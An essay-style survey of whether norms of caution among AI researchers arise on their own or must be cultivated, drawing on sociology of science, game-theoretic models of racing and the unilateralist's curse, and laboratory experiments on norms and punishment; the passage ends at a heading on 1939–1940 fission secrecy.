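# Norms of Caution Among AI Researchers: Do They Arise on Their Own or Need Deliberate Cultivation?

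## What a norm of caution is and how one can arise

A norm of caution is a shared expectation within a profession that members will limit, delay, contain or review risky work. Members uphold it by approving of colleagues who comply and disapproving of those who don't. Physicists and biologists have at times followed such norms before any law required it. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, is a younger field and underlies nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). For most of its history its results could do little damage, but that has changed. People who study the field disagree about whether its researchers will become cautious on their own or whether someone has to cultivate that caution deliberately.

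Part of the difficulty is dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who want to break into it. Banning harmful research does little good when the same paper helps both groups, so caution in such fields is often about how and when work goes ahead.

In practice it takes four main forms:

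- Withholding a result. Researchers keep a finding, or the details needed to reproduce it, out of print, as some physicists tried to do with nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940.
- Pausing a line of work. An agreed temporary halt to a defined class of research is a moratorium. Biologists observed one on certain gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975.
- Containing an experiment. The work continues behind a barrier, such as a sealed laboratory for a virus or, for an AI system, a computer with no connection to the internet.
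- Submitting to review. Someone outside the project examines the plans or the results before the next step, and can object.

Containment takes money and causes some inconvenience. Withholding findings can deprive a scientist of credit for a discovery, which usually matters more to them, so a field that readily accepts sealed laboratories may still resist secrecy.

### Laws, policies and private scruples

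A norm is easiest to distinguish from a law or a company policy by what happens to someone who breaks it. A court or a regulator punishes a breach of law, whatever the offender's colleagues think. A company policy binds staff for as long as management keeps it. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in June 2026. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would apply as its models grew more capable, used the word "commit" freely. Later versions weakened much of that wording. The change illustrates how little a policy binds the people who write it, though Shah approves of the change because he thinks research moves too fast for fixed promises.

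A private scruple also differs from a norm. A researcher may drop a project out of conscience while colleagues continue with theirs, and nobody thinks worse of those colleagues. The scruple becomes a norm only when colleagues would disapprove of someone who went ahead. From outside, an unpublished paper looks the same whether its author feared prosecution, obeyed a manager, followed their conscience or expected other researchers to disapprove.

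Safety culture is broader than a norm and means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation or profession treats hazards in daily work. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses bridge building as an example. An engineer simulates the bridge under many conditions and requires the computed force on every steel part to stay below the steel's strength divided by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, no beam should carry more than a third of what it can bear. Simulation and statistics do not fully determine how large the factor should be, and according to the paper, society addresses this by embedding the designer in a safety culture. The paper predicts that the feedback loops in advanced AI, especially in systems that learn by interacting with people, will be even harder to analyse than those in a bridge.

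### Three origins, and how to tell them apart

A spontaneous norm grows out of researchers' ordinary dealings with one another, without anyone organising to create it. In machine learning, for example, a few groups might embarrass themselves by releasing a tool that others misuse. Reviewers might then start asking about misuse, and new students would learn to expect the question.

A norm is cultivated when identifiable people in or near the field set out to create it through persuasion, meetings, training or professional rules. In January 2015, for example, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, drafted an open letter urging researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful. Thousands had signed it by the time Quanta Magazine published *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

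External pressure, the remaining origin, covers law, the threat of law, liability, funders' conditions and public protest, all acting on a field from outside.

Most real norms arise in more than one way. Russell's letter may have persuaded its signatories, or it may have given people who already agreed with him a statement to sign. Organisers often get a hearing because legislators have begun to take an interest. Once a norm exists, a parliament may write it into law, and obedience is then weak evidence of what the profession expects of its members.

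Some kinds of evidence can still help show whether restraint began with the researchers themselves, with a campaign or with the law. Dates are the easiest to check. If researchers held back before anyone had campaigned and before any lawmaker had noticed, neither campaign nor law can have started the restraint. Letters and minutes are better evidence than public statements, since people under pressure have good reason to describe a forced step as a voluntary one. When laboratories under different legal systems behave alike, the law of any one country explains less. Perhaps the best test comes when outside pressure ends, for example because the organisers have retired or a threatened bill has failed. Researchers who have made the norm their own will go on observing it for some time, while those who were only complying will stop. All of this evidence depends on the researchers having given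 something up, since withholding a result that no journal wanted shows very little.

### What caution competes with

Science already had strong norms when these questions arose, and some of them conflict with caution. The American sociologist Robert Merton described them in a 1942 essay. One, which he called "communism" in a non-political sense, holds that findings belong to the whole scientific community, so scientists should not keep them secret. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the 18th-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton thought colleagues might admire Cavendish's modesty, but that it was misplaced by the standards of science as an institution.

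In a later paper, published in 1957, Merton discussed the reward for publishing first. Scientists gain recognition for originality, and the credit goes to whoever announces a discovery first. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result therefore breaks an old rule of the profession and leaves the credit to a less careful rival.

There is also a good argument for openness that doesn't depend on ambition. Merton counted organised scepticism among the norms of science, and colleagues cannot check work they have not seen. Secrecy may keep a hazard from spreading, but it may also protect a mistake. Containment hardly interferes with checking, provided that the results are eventually released, which is one reason to expect it to spread more easily than secrecy as a norm.

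Machine learning inherited these habits and also tended to develop techniques without regard to their purpose. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described AI as a field that had focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and proposed expanding it to include benefit to society. Russell has puzzled over why his colleagues did not do this unprompted. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he wondered whether engineers were continuing out of inertia on a course they had never thought of leaving, or whether he was wrong about the danger.

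### Baum on extrinsic and intrinsic measures

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) is the most direct treatment of how to change such habits. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, divides the available measures into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures influence researchers from outside, through constraints that require or forbid certain designs or incentives that reward some designs more than others. They are generally meant for designers who would otherwise choose badly, so they need inspectors and penalties. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build safe and beneficial systems. Baum's examples include cultivating social norms, sending the message through people whom researchers respect, framing it attractively, and stigmatizing harmful work.

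Baum argues that most earlier thinking dealt with extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones matter at least as much, because a community's reaction to an outside rule can decide whether the rule succeeds. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their animals work well even though the authorities rarely enforce them. A ban on burning the American flag, by contrast, might lead more people to burn flags in protest.

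The claim is plausible but has little support. Neither example concerns AI, and the flag case is a conjecture about a law that does not exist. Baum acknowledges that little research existed on promoting beneficial AI and that he had to borrow from areas such as environmental protection. Perhaps the dog law came first and helped create the disapproval that now enforces it. If so, external pressure can produce a norm as well as depend on one.

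Cultivating a norm is an intrinsic measure and passing a law is an extrinsic one, but a norm that arises on its own is neither, because nobody sets out to create it. Baum started from the premise that the AI field paid little regard to social impacts, which implies that waiting for such a norm would not be enough. Baum (2018) later used the term "intellectualist", in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, for people who develop AI for intellectual reasons, and any intrinsic measure would have to win them over.

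### What four observers expect of AI researchers

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, sees much less need for a campaign for caution. His 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* treats AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early 20th century. Given this record, Pinker finds it strange to suppose that engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines. In a reply to Russell, published on the blog Why Evolution Is True in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he points out that even his food processor has a safety guard.

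Pinker's own history of the falling death rates, however, includes governments as well as engineers, and both learned from accident statistics. Regulation and repeated injury are as much a part of that history as professional habit. It gives grounds for confidence about AI if failures happen often enough, and stay small enough, for people to learn from them.

In a 2020 debate with Russell, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, Pinker conceded that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community". He still thought the extinction scenarios too far-fetched to count as engineering, and his view has changed little since. In September 2026, he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published under a subtitle acknowledging that the dangers of AI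 are real. Two months later, he again distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

Russell and Pinker draw different lessons from the same comparison. Russell had said in an interview that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down; people "just call it building bridges". Pinker quoted this in the debate as a description of how engineers already think, while Russell sees it as a goal that AI has yet to reach. Russell told Pinker that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how a particular design will fail and saying that designers should choose another. Refusing to discuss the failures reminded him of the party committee at Chernobyl. He also did not trust testing alone, since Intel had tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a flaw that caused some arithmetic errors.

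Russell believed in 2020 that the change was under way. A former president of the main American AI society had written a friendly letter saying that five years earlier everyone had thought Russell was nuts, and that the field should now be grateful to him for raising the risks. One letter is weak evidence about a whole profession, but it describes a norm that Russell cultivated. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* raises a separate difficulty for the comparison with engineering. If "AI safety" means preventing harm from AI in general, treating it as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some projects that belong to it.

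Russell has since given outside pressure a much larger role. In 2020 he did not find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings followed by a fix or strong restrictions. According to the published summary of The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he now argues that developers put speed and profit ahead of safety, and that the danger is grave without effective regulation.

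Shah came closest to predicting that care would appear by default. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley in August 2019, when he spoke to the research group AI Impacts. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even if the people then devoted to preventing this did nothing more. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that it would fail in small ways first and researchers would fix the causes. He also thought developers had strong reason to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

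Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened this to a 90 percent chance that AI systems would be safe. That is broader than Shah's estimate, because he was considering only systems that pursue goals other than ours. His thought experiment also assumed the safety work already done and the conscientious researchers already in the field, so it included some earlier cultivation. His estimate depended on gradual progress as well. If AI leapt suddenly from below human level to far above it, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70 percent.

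Shah's main example was fairness. After someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unequally, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to do so. He was therefore predicting that the field would fix problems after they appeared, which it can do without any norm of holding back. He also said that historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers think, could change his mind.

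In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah said nobody had a compelling argument that AI would be either dangerous or safe by default. In the 2026 conversation with 80,000 Hours, he still expected people to see many problems coming and deal with them, though working inside a large company had led him to qualify that view. He said outsiders do best to think of AI companies as apathetic about safety, because even companies that care can make only a few safety changes at a time, and short launch schedules limit testing. He now favours outside auditors who know the details. Shah also recalled that when he asked researchers at Google DeepMind what had changed their minds about safety, all but about one named an advance in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. Concern can evidently spread without a campaign, but a norm of caution also requires researchers to expect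 their colleagues to hold back.

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that a safety culture is vital for AI but hard to establish in the field. Where staff do not care about safety, audits and standards turn into box-ticking, or companies cheat, as carmakers did on emissions tests. Safety culture is easier to maintain in airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants, where staff meet the hazards regularly and drills and checklists keep them attentive. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible. Researchers also disagree about what the risks are, and it is hard to write a checklist for an accident that has never happened.

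Manheim adds that AI companies took their habits from universities, where openness is the rule and few people consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed. This is almost the opposite of the inheritance Pinker describes. Manheim's proposed remedies include systematic risk analysis, red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults before others do) and audits. Audits would at least make it common knowledge when a company is unsafe, but he concedes that they help most where people already put safety first. Elsewhere, somebody still has to persuade people to do so.

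## Theory and laboratory experiments on restraint in groups

Rohin Shah was optimistic partly because AI developers have a self-interest in avoiding a catastrophe, which would hurt them as much as anyone else. Yet people who all want to avoid a disaster sometimes cause it together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain when this happens. Economists and psychologists have partly tested the theory by watching volunteers play such games for money.

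### Conventions and costlier norms

Some shared rules need almost no enforcement because people have more reason to follow them when most others do. Once most drivers in a country keep to the right, for example, driving on the left is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts conventions like this one with norms of cooperation, where a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. Widespread compliance with a norm of restraint can increase the reward for breaking it. If every other laboratory withholds a dangerous result, the one that publishes it gets all the credit.

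In her 1977 book *The Emergence of Norms*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit sorted norms by the problems they solve. Coordination norms help people whose interests coincide, such as friends trying to meet in a large city. Prisoner's dilemma norms help people who would each gain by letting the others down but would all lose if everyone did so. Norms of partiality keep an unequal arrangement stable, which benefits whoever is already ahead.

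On her account, even coordination norms do not always arise on their own. People who face the same problem repeatedly tend to find a solution and stick to it. When the problem is new, they have no past practice to copy, and some authority usually has to announce a rule. Halting a new class of experiments is such a problem, so researchers who all want to stop may still need someone to say when the halt begins and which experiments it covers.

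Prisoner's dilemma norms also need sanctions. In one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, two soldiers man mortars during an attack. Each is tempted to run and leave the other to fight, but both do badly if both run. Mines laid behind them would make running as dangerous as staying. The army could also punish deserters, or the soldiers' sense of honour could keep them at their posts. In science, a law works like military discipline and a norm of caution works like honour.

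The philosopher Adrian Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, objected that the dilemma produces none of these remedies. If both soldiers care only about themselves, honour has to come from outside the dilemma, and nothing in their situation makes it more likely than punishment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, also finds the book more convincing on what norms do than on how they begin. If they are right, a profession's need for a norm of caution is a poor reason to expect one to develop.

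Norms of partiality are relevant to AI too, because a company with a lead has something to gain if everyone slows down. Ullmann-Margalit thought that such norms could disguise an exercise of power because they seem impersonal. A company that is behind might therefore distrust a leader's call for caution even when the hazard is real.

### What researchers expect of one another

Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who has also run many experiments on norms, gives a more exact definition in *The Rules We Live By*. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they also believe that those who expect them to follow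 it might punish a violation.

Someone with such a conditional preference can sincerely support a rule and still break it. Bicchieri describes a country where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, but it is common and tolerated, so a person who condemns it may still pay a bribe. Similarly, a researcher who favours withholding hazardous results might publish one after watching competitors do so.

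People also misjudge what others think. In an Oregon study from the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. If AI researchers similarly underestimate their colleagues' willingness to be cautious, a norm of caution could fail even though most of them would be willing to follow it. They would lack common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the general view and knows that the others know it too. Employees of AI companies tried to create such common knowledge with a public statement in 2026.

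Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may survive for a long time because nobody sees the violations, then decay very quickly once people learn how common they are. Agreements between laboratories may face this difficulty, because a laboratory that has agreed not to pursue some line of work can resume it privately long before anyone outside finds out.

### A game between two laboratories

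A laboratory's restraint can depend heavily on what it expects others to do, as a small example shows. Two laboratories must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back from a risky experiment. The table gives the value of each outcome to the laboratory making the choice.

| | The other holds back | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Go ahead** | 3 | 2 |

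Each laboratory would most like both to hold back. The worst outcome for each is to hold back alone, because the experiment happens anyway and the rival gets the credit. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, and otherwise prefers to go ahead.

Let *p* be the probability that one laboratory assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back does at least as well only if *p* is at least 2/3. A laboratory that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from going ahead, so it will go ahead. If its rival reasons the same way, each will get 2 instead of the 4 they could have had.

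If the payoff for going ahead alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first laboratory to publish will win a famous prize, going ahead is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than 4*p*, the value of holding back, for every probability *p*. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance no longer helps, because even a laboratory certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by going ahead and only 4 by holding back.

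Bicchieri argues that a norm can turn the second kind of game back into the first. Suppose colleagues think badly of a laboratory that goes ahead while its rival holds back, and the lost standing is worth 2 points. The payoff for going ahead alone falls from 5 to 3, and mutual restraint becomes stable again. But disapproval doesn't guarantee restraint, because each laboratory still needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will hold back.

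That confidence is harder to reach when there are more laboratories. Suppose a laboratory has five rivals, and any one of them going ahead would cancel the benefit of the others' restraint. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 92 percent likely to hold back for the chance that all five do so to reach two-thirds. With ten rivals, each must be about 96 percent likely to hold back.

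### Punishing those who fail to punish

A scientist who criticises a powerful colleague may lose a collaborator or a friendly reviewer, while the whole field shares the benefit. Everyone would therefore rather someone else spoke up. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored this problem in 1986 with a computer simulation he called the norms game.

Twenty simulated agents take turns deciding whether to break a rule. Breaking it gains an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other 19. The chance that each of the others notices varies from one opportunity to the next, and any agent that notices can give up 2 points to take 9 from the offender. Agents differ in boldness, how large a risk of being seen they will accept, and in vengefulness, how likely they are to punish an offence they see. After every four rounds, the program copies the more successful agents, removes the least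 successful and makes a few random changes.

Agents who punish lose points that other agents keep, so vengefulness tends to die out. Boldness then spreads and the norm collapses. Axelrod next added a metanorm, a rule that agents should also punish anyone who sees an offence and doesn't punish it. The norm took hold in all five runs of this second version, each lasting 100 generations.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models on computers far more powerful than Axelrod's and ran each one 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses in the first model. In the second, the norm usually took hold within 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but usually collapsed in the long run.

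The reason is somewhat relevant to professions that deal with rare hazards. Once the norm is well established, almost nobody breaks it, and the few who do choose moments when they are unlikely to be seen. Agents who would not punish an offence are therefore seldom found out. Vengefulness gradually declines unnoticed, and when offences return, too few agents react. Oddly, raising the gain from an offence from 3 to 10 points made the norm far more durable, because more frequent offences kept agents used to punishing. David Manheim made a similar point about safety culture in hospitals and airlines.

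The second model also relied on heavy penalties for bystanders. An agent could gain 3 points from an offence in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people may complain to a colleague who comes late to a meeting but rarely to those who don't complain. When they cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the points lost by imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly.

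This evidence doesn't prove that lasting norms need metanorms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2004 model by Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle in which trust between strangers emerges without metanorms, through repeated dealings among agents who cooperate conditionally. Simulations are useful for showing that a mechanism could work, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. They provide little evidence of how often the mechanism would work in a real profession.

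### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that restraint can fail even without self-interest or a lack of confidence in others. Suppose that the members of a group care only about the common good, and that any of them can alone take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, that would do more harm than good. Each member estimates the step's value honestly but imperfectly. The step will be taken if even one member overestimates its value enough to act, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member.

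If each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten groups and a 10 percent chance for each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With 50 groups it is over 99 percent, even though each group still has a 90 percent chance of judging correctly.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the original problem, the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders valued the item less. Sensible bidders allow for this by offering less than they think the item is worth. Researchers could similarly ask, before they publish, what it would mean if everyone else with the same result had decided to keep quiet.

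Bostrom and his co-authors calculated how far this caution should go in a simple case. They assumed that the true values of possible projects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each person's errors in estimating them follow the same curve. Someone deciding alone should go ahead with any project they estimate to be worth more than zero. When two people can each act, each should go ahead only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1.

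"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several examples from outside the laboratory. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. A clearer failure came in 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm.

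The curse also arises when a joint effort needs every member to take part, because one member can spoil it by refusing. Frédéric Joliot did this in 1939 when he refused to join other physicists in keeping fission research secret. A pact to withhold a result has both problems, because anyone who disagrees can end the pact by publishing.

Sharing evidence may bring the estimates closer together, but discussing a dangerous discovery can spread it. For such cases, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proposed a form of deference summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Researchers keep their own opinion but let the group, or someone acting for it, decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, though few would accept it. Review by a journal or a committee applies the same principle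 in a more acceptable form. Deference works only if people who disagree with the decision obey it, so it is itself a norm that somebody has to establish.

The 65 percent figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent. If the ten groups read the same papers and rely on the same advisers, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and if their judgments are identical, the chance falls back to 10 percent. The argument also applies only to steps that are harmful. When a step is beneficial, having many people able to take it helps, because some of them may be too timid. This is one reason to be wary of how the idea is used. The forum post *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

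### Racing, and making cooperation easier

Competition can also tempt teams to skimp on safety, which the curse leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

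Three other parameters determine how much safety the teams give up: the number of teams, *n*; their enmity, *e*; and the range over which their capabilities vary, μ. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

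In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But it also adds a risk of disaster of ε/*n* from the cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain equals this added risk when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

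With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five. No team in the model wants a disaster, and every team would be better off if all of them were more careful.

Surprisingly, more information increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ raised to 2, both teams choose full safety if neither knows anything about capabilities. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if both capabilities are public, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to reduce safety. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a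 great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

This result need not conflict with the game between two laboratories, where confidence that the other side would hold back made restraint possible. Here the knowledge is of a rival's capabilities, and learning that a rival is nearly as capable as you are is not reassuring. In practice the two kinds of knowledge are difficult to separate, because inspectors who check whether a laboratory has paused will probably also learn how advanced it is. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can get in the way of building trust.

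Their teams cannot bargain, disapprove of one another or build a reputation. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave more attention to what developers can change, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identify five factors that make cooperation easier, and these correspond closely to the numbers in the laboratory game. High trust means a high probability that the other will hold back. The other four concern payoffs:

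- Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth more.
- Low exposure: holding back alone costs less.
- Low advantage: going ahead alone gains less.
- Shared downside: it is worse for everyone if both go ahead.

In the first version of the game, changing any one of these payoffs by one point lowers the confidence needed from two-thirds to one-half. If all four change by one point, holding back is never the worse choice, whatever the other laboratory does. In the second version, which has a payoff of 5, no single one-point change gives a laboratory a positive reason to hold back.

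Some of the proposed changes only correct mistakes. Developers may wrongly believe that they can ignore safety risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. They may also care too much about being ahead of a rival and too little about how well they do in absolute terms. Persuasion can help correct these errors. But if a laboratory really would gain 5 by going ahead, better information won't give it a reason to stop, so the payoff itself has to change.

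### Experiments on conventions

In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether a convention can emerge without anyone planning it. They put online volunteers into groups of 24 to 96 and repeatedly paired them up. Both members of a pair saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they did not. Players learned only what their own partners had typed, and nobody told them that the whole group might settle on one name.

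When anyone in the group could meet anyone else, the whole group eventually settled on one name. When players met only a few fixed neighbours, different parts of the network settled on different names. A convention can therefore arise from ordinary interactions alone, and the pattern of contacts affects how far it spreads. Machine learning researchers meet at a few large conferences and read the same papers, which ought to help a convention spread among them. But in the experiment, no player had any reason to prefer one name to another, and nobody gave anything up by agreeing.

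Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues later studied how a determined minority can change a convention. In their 2018 experiment, ten online groups each settled on a name, and the experimenters then introduced confederates who always used a different one. Confederates generally overturned the convention if they made up at least about 25 percent of a group, and the change was abrupt. Smaller minorities failed.

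This suggests that a cultivated norm does not need a majority to begin with, but the figure of 25 percent should not be carried over to caution. Once enough people use the new name, everyone else earns more by switching, whereas the last few holdouts against a norm of restraint may earn more by not adopting it. The confederates were also indifferent to losing money, which is unlikely to be true of a quarter of a profession.

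### Experiments on cooperation and punishment

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied cooperation in a 2002 experiment with 240 students. The students played in groups of four whose membership changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Each student received 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a group project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. The group received 1.6 units in total, but the contributor got back only 0.4, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

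Without punishment, contributions fell as the rounds went by. In other rounds, students could see what everybody had given and then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Contributions rose and stayed high in these rounds. About 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once, although they would never meet that person again and could not profit if that person gave more later. Agents that did this in Axelrod's simulations would have died out. Real people seem to get angry enough at free riders to pay for the satisfaction of punishing them, which makes norms of restraint more feasible than the simulations suggest.

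Groups with unequal members can also form norms of contributing if members can punish each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2013 experiment in which Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl varied how much money members had, how much they could give or how much they gained from a shared project. No norm of contributing emerged without punishment, and every group moved towards free riding. When punishment was possible, a substantial share of groups reached the highest possible contributions, while others settled on rules about each member's fair share. Members also disagreed about which rule was right, as large and small AI companies might if they had to share the burden of slowing down.

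Punishment sometimes harms the group. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world. Participants in some cities often punished those who had given the most, and cooperation suffered. Abbink and colleagues found in 2017 that peer punishment can also keep a wasteful norm in place. Researchers in a profession used to openness might likewise disapprove of a colleague who withholds a paper.

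A norm of caution could conflict with the openness that Robert Merton included among the norms of science. In a 2010 experiment on conflicting norms, Erte Xiao and Bicchieri had one player decide whether to pass money to another, who could then return some of it. When both started with equal amounts, fairness and gratitude both called for returning something, and most second players did. When the first player started with twice as much, keeping the money made the two more equal, and most second players kept it. When the two principles conflicted, then, most followed the one that favored them. A researcher who has to choose between openness and caution may likewise choose openness because it brings a publication.

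In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Xiao gave players money to divide with a stranger. Some learned what earlier players had done, some learned what earlier players thought people ought to do, and some learned both. Either kind of information changed behaviour on its own, but when the two conflicted, only what others had done made a difference. A code of conduct that leading laboratories openly ignore is therefore unlikely to restrain other laboratories.

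It also matters whether others can see what a person chose. In another 2010 experiment, by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, a proposer could offer a recipient an even split of $10, an $8 to $2 split in the proposer's favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most people considered both the even split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin toss most often when the recipient could see which option they had picked. When the recipient could not tell whether the proposer or a coin had decided the result, proposers most often took the $8.

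### An uncertain danger line

A 2012 experiment on climate change by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg came closer to the problem of catastrophic risk. Students in groups of ten exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges, and could then contribute to a common pool. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum.

When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 units, groups usually managed to avoid the loss. A player who expected the other nine to give 135 could see that giving the last 15 would prevent the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. This uncertainty turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because one more unit lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth less to the player than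 the unit itself.

In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. This result is among the least encouraging for restraint, because AI researchers disagree about whether a dangerous threshold exists, let alone where it is. It also gives some support to Shah's hope for early warnings. Small failures might show researchers roughly where the danger begins, if they all interpret those failures the same way.

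### From games to a profession

Theory and experiments together suggest that restraint is most likely when few laboratories can do the dangerous work, each can see what the others are doing, going ahead alone brings little reward, and researchers broadly agree on where the danger starts. The first two conditions give containment another advantage over secrecy. An inspector can look at a sealed laboratory, whereas secrecy requires silence from everyone who makes the same discovery, including people who have never heard of the agreement.

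Players who can discuss a game beforehand generally cooperate more, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2007 study by Bicchieri and Azi Lev-On in which conversation helped only when players could talk about relevant subjects. Meetings between rival laboratories may do little to promote caution if lawyers or managers keep participants from discussing it.

Predicting what a real profession will do is much harder. Experimenters tell volunteers the payoffs, but AI laboratories have to guess them. A laboratory that overestimates its rival's reward for going ahead may see a prisoner's dilemma where the rival sees an assurance game. Researchers may cooperate better than strangers do, because they know one another for decades and care about their reputations. But a researcher who wants to hold back may have an employer who does not, whereas a student in an experiment decides alone.

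The experiments are also weaker evidence for spontaneous norms of restraint than they first appear. Fehr and Gächter's students punished free riders without anyone urging them to, but they did so within a system the experimenters had built. The experimenters showed every player what the others had contributed, set a price for punishment and enforced the fines. In a profession, somebody has to provide the same information, rules and enforcement.

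## The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret, 1939–1940

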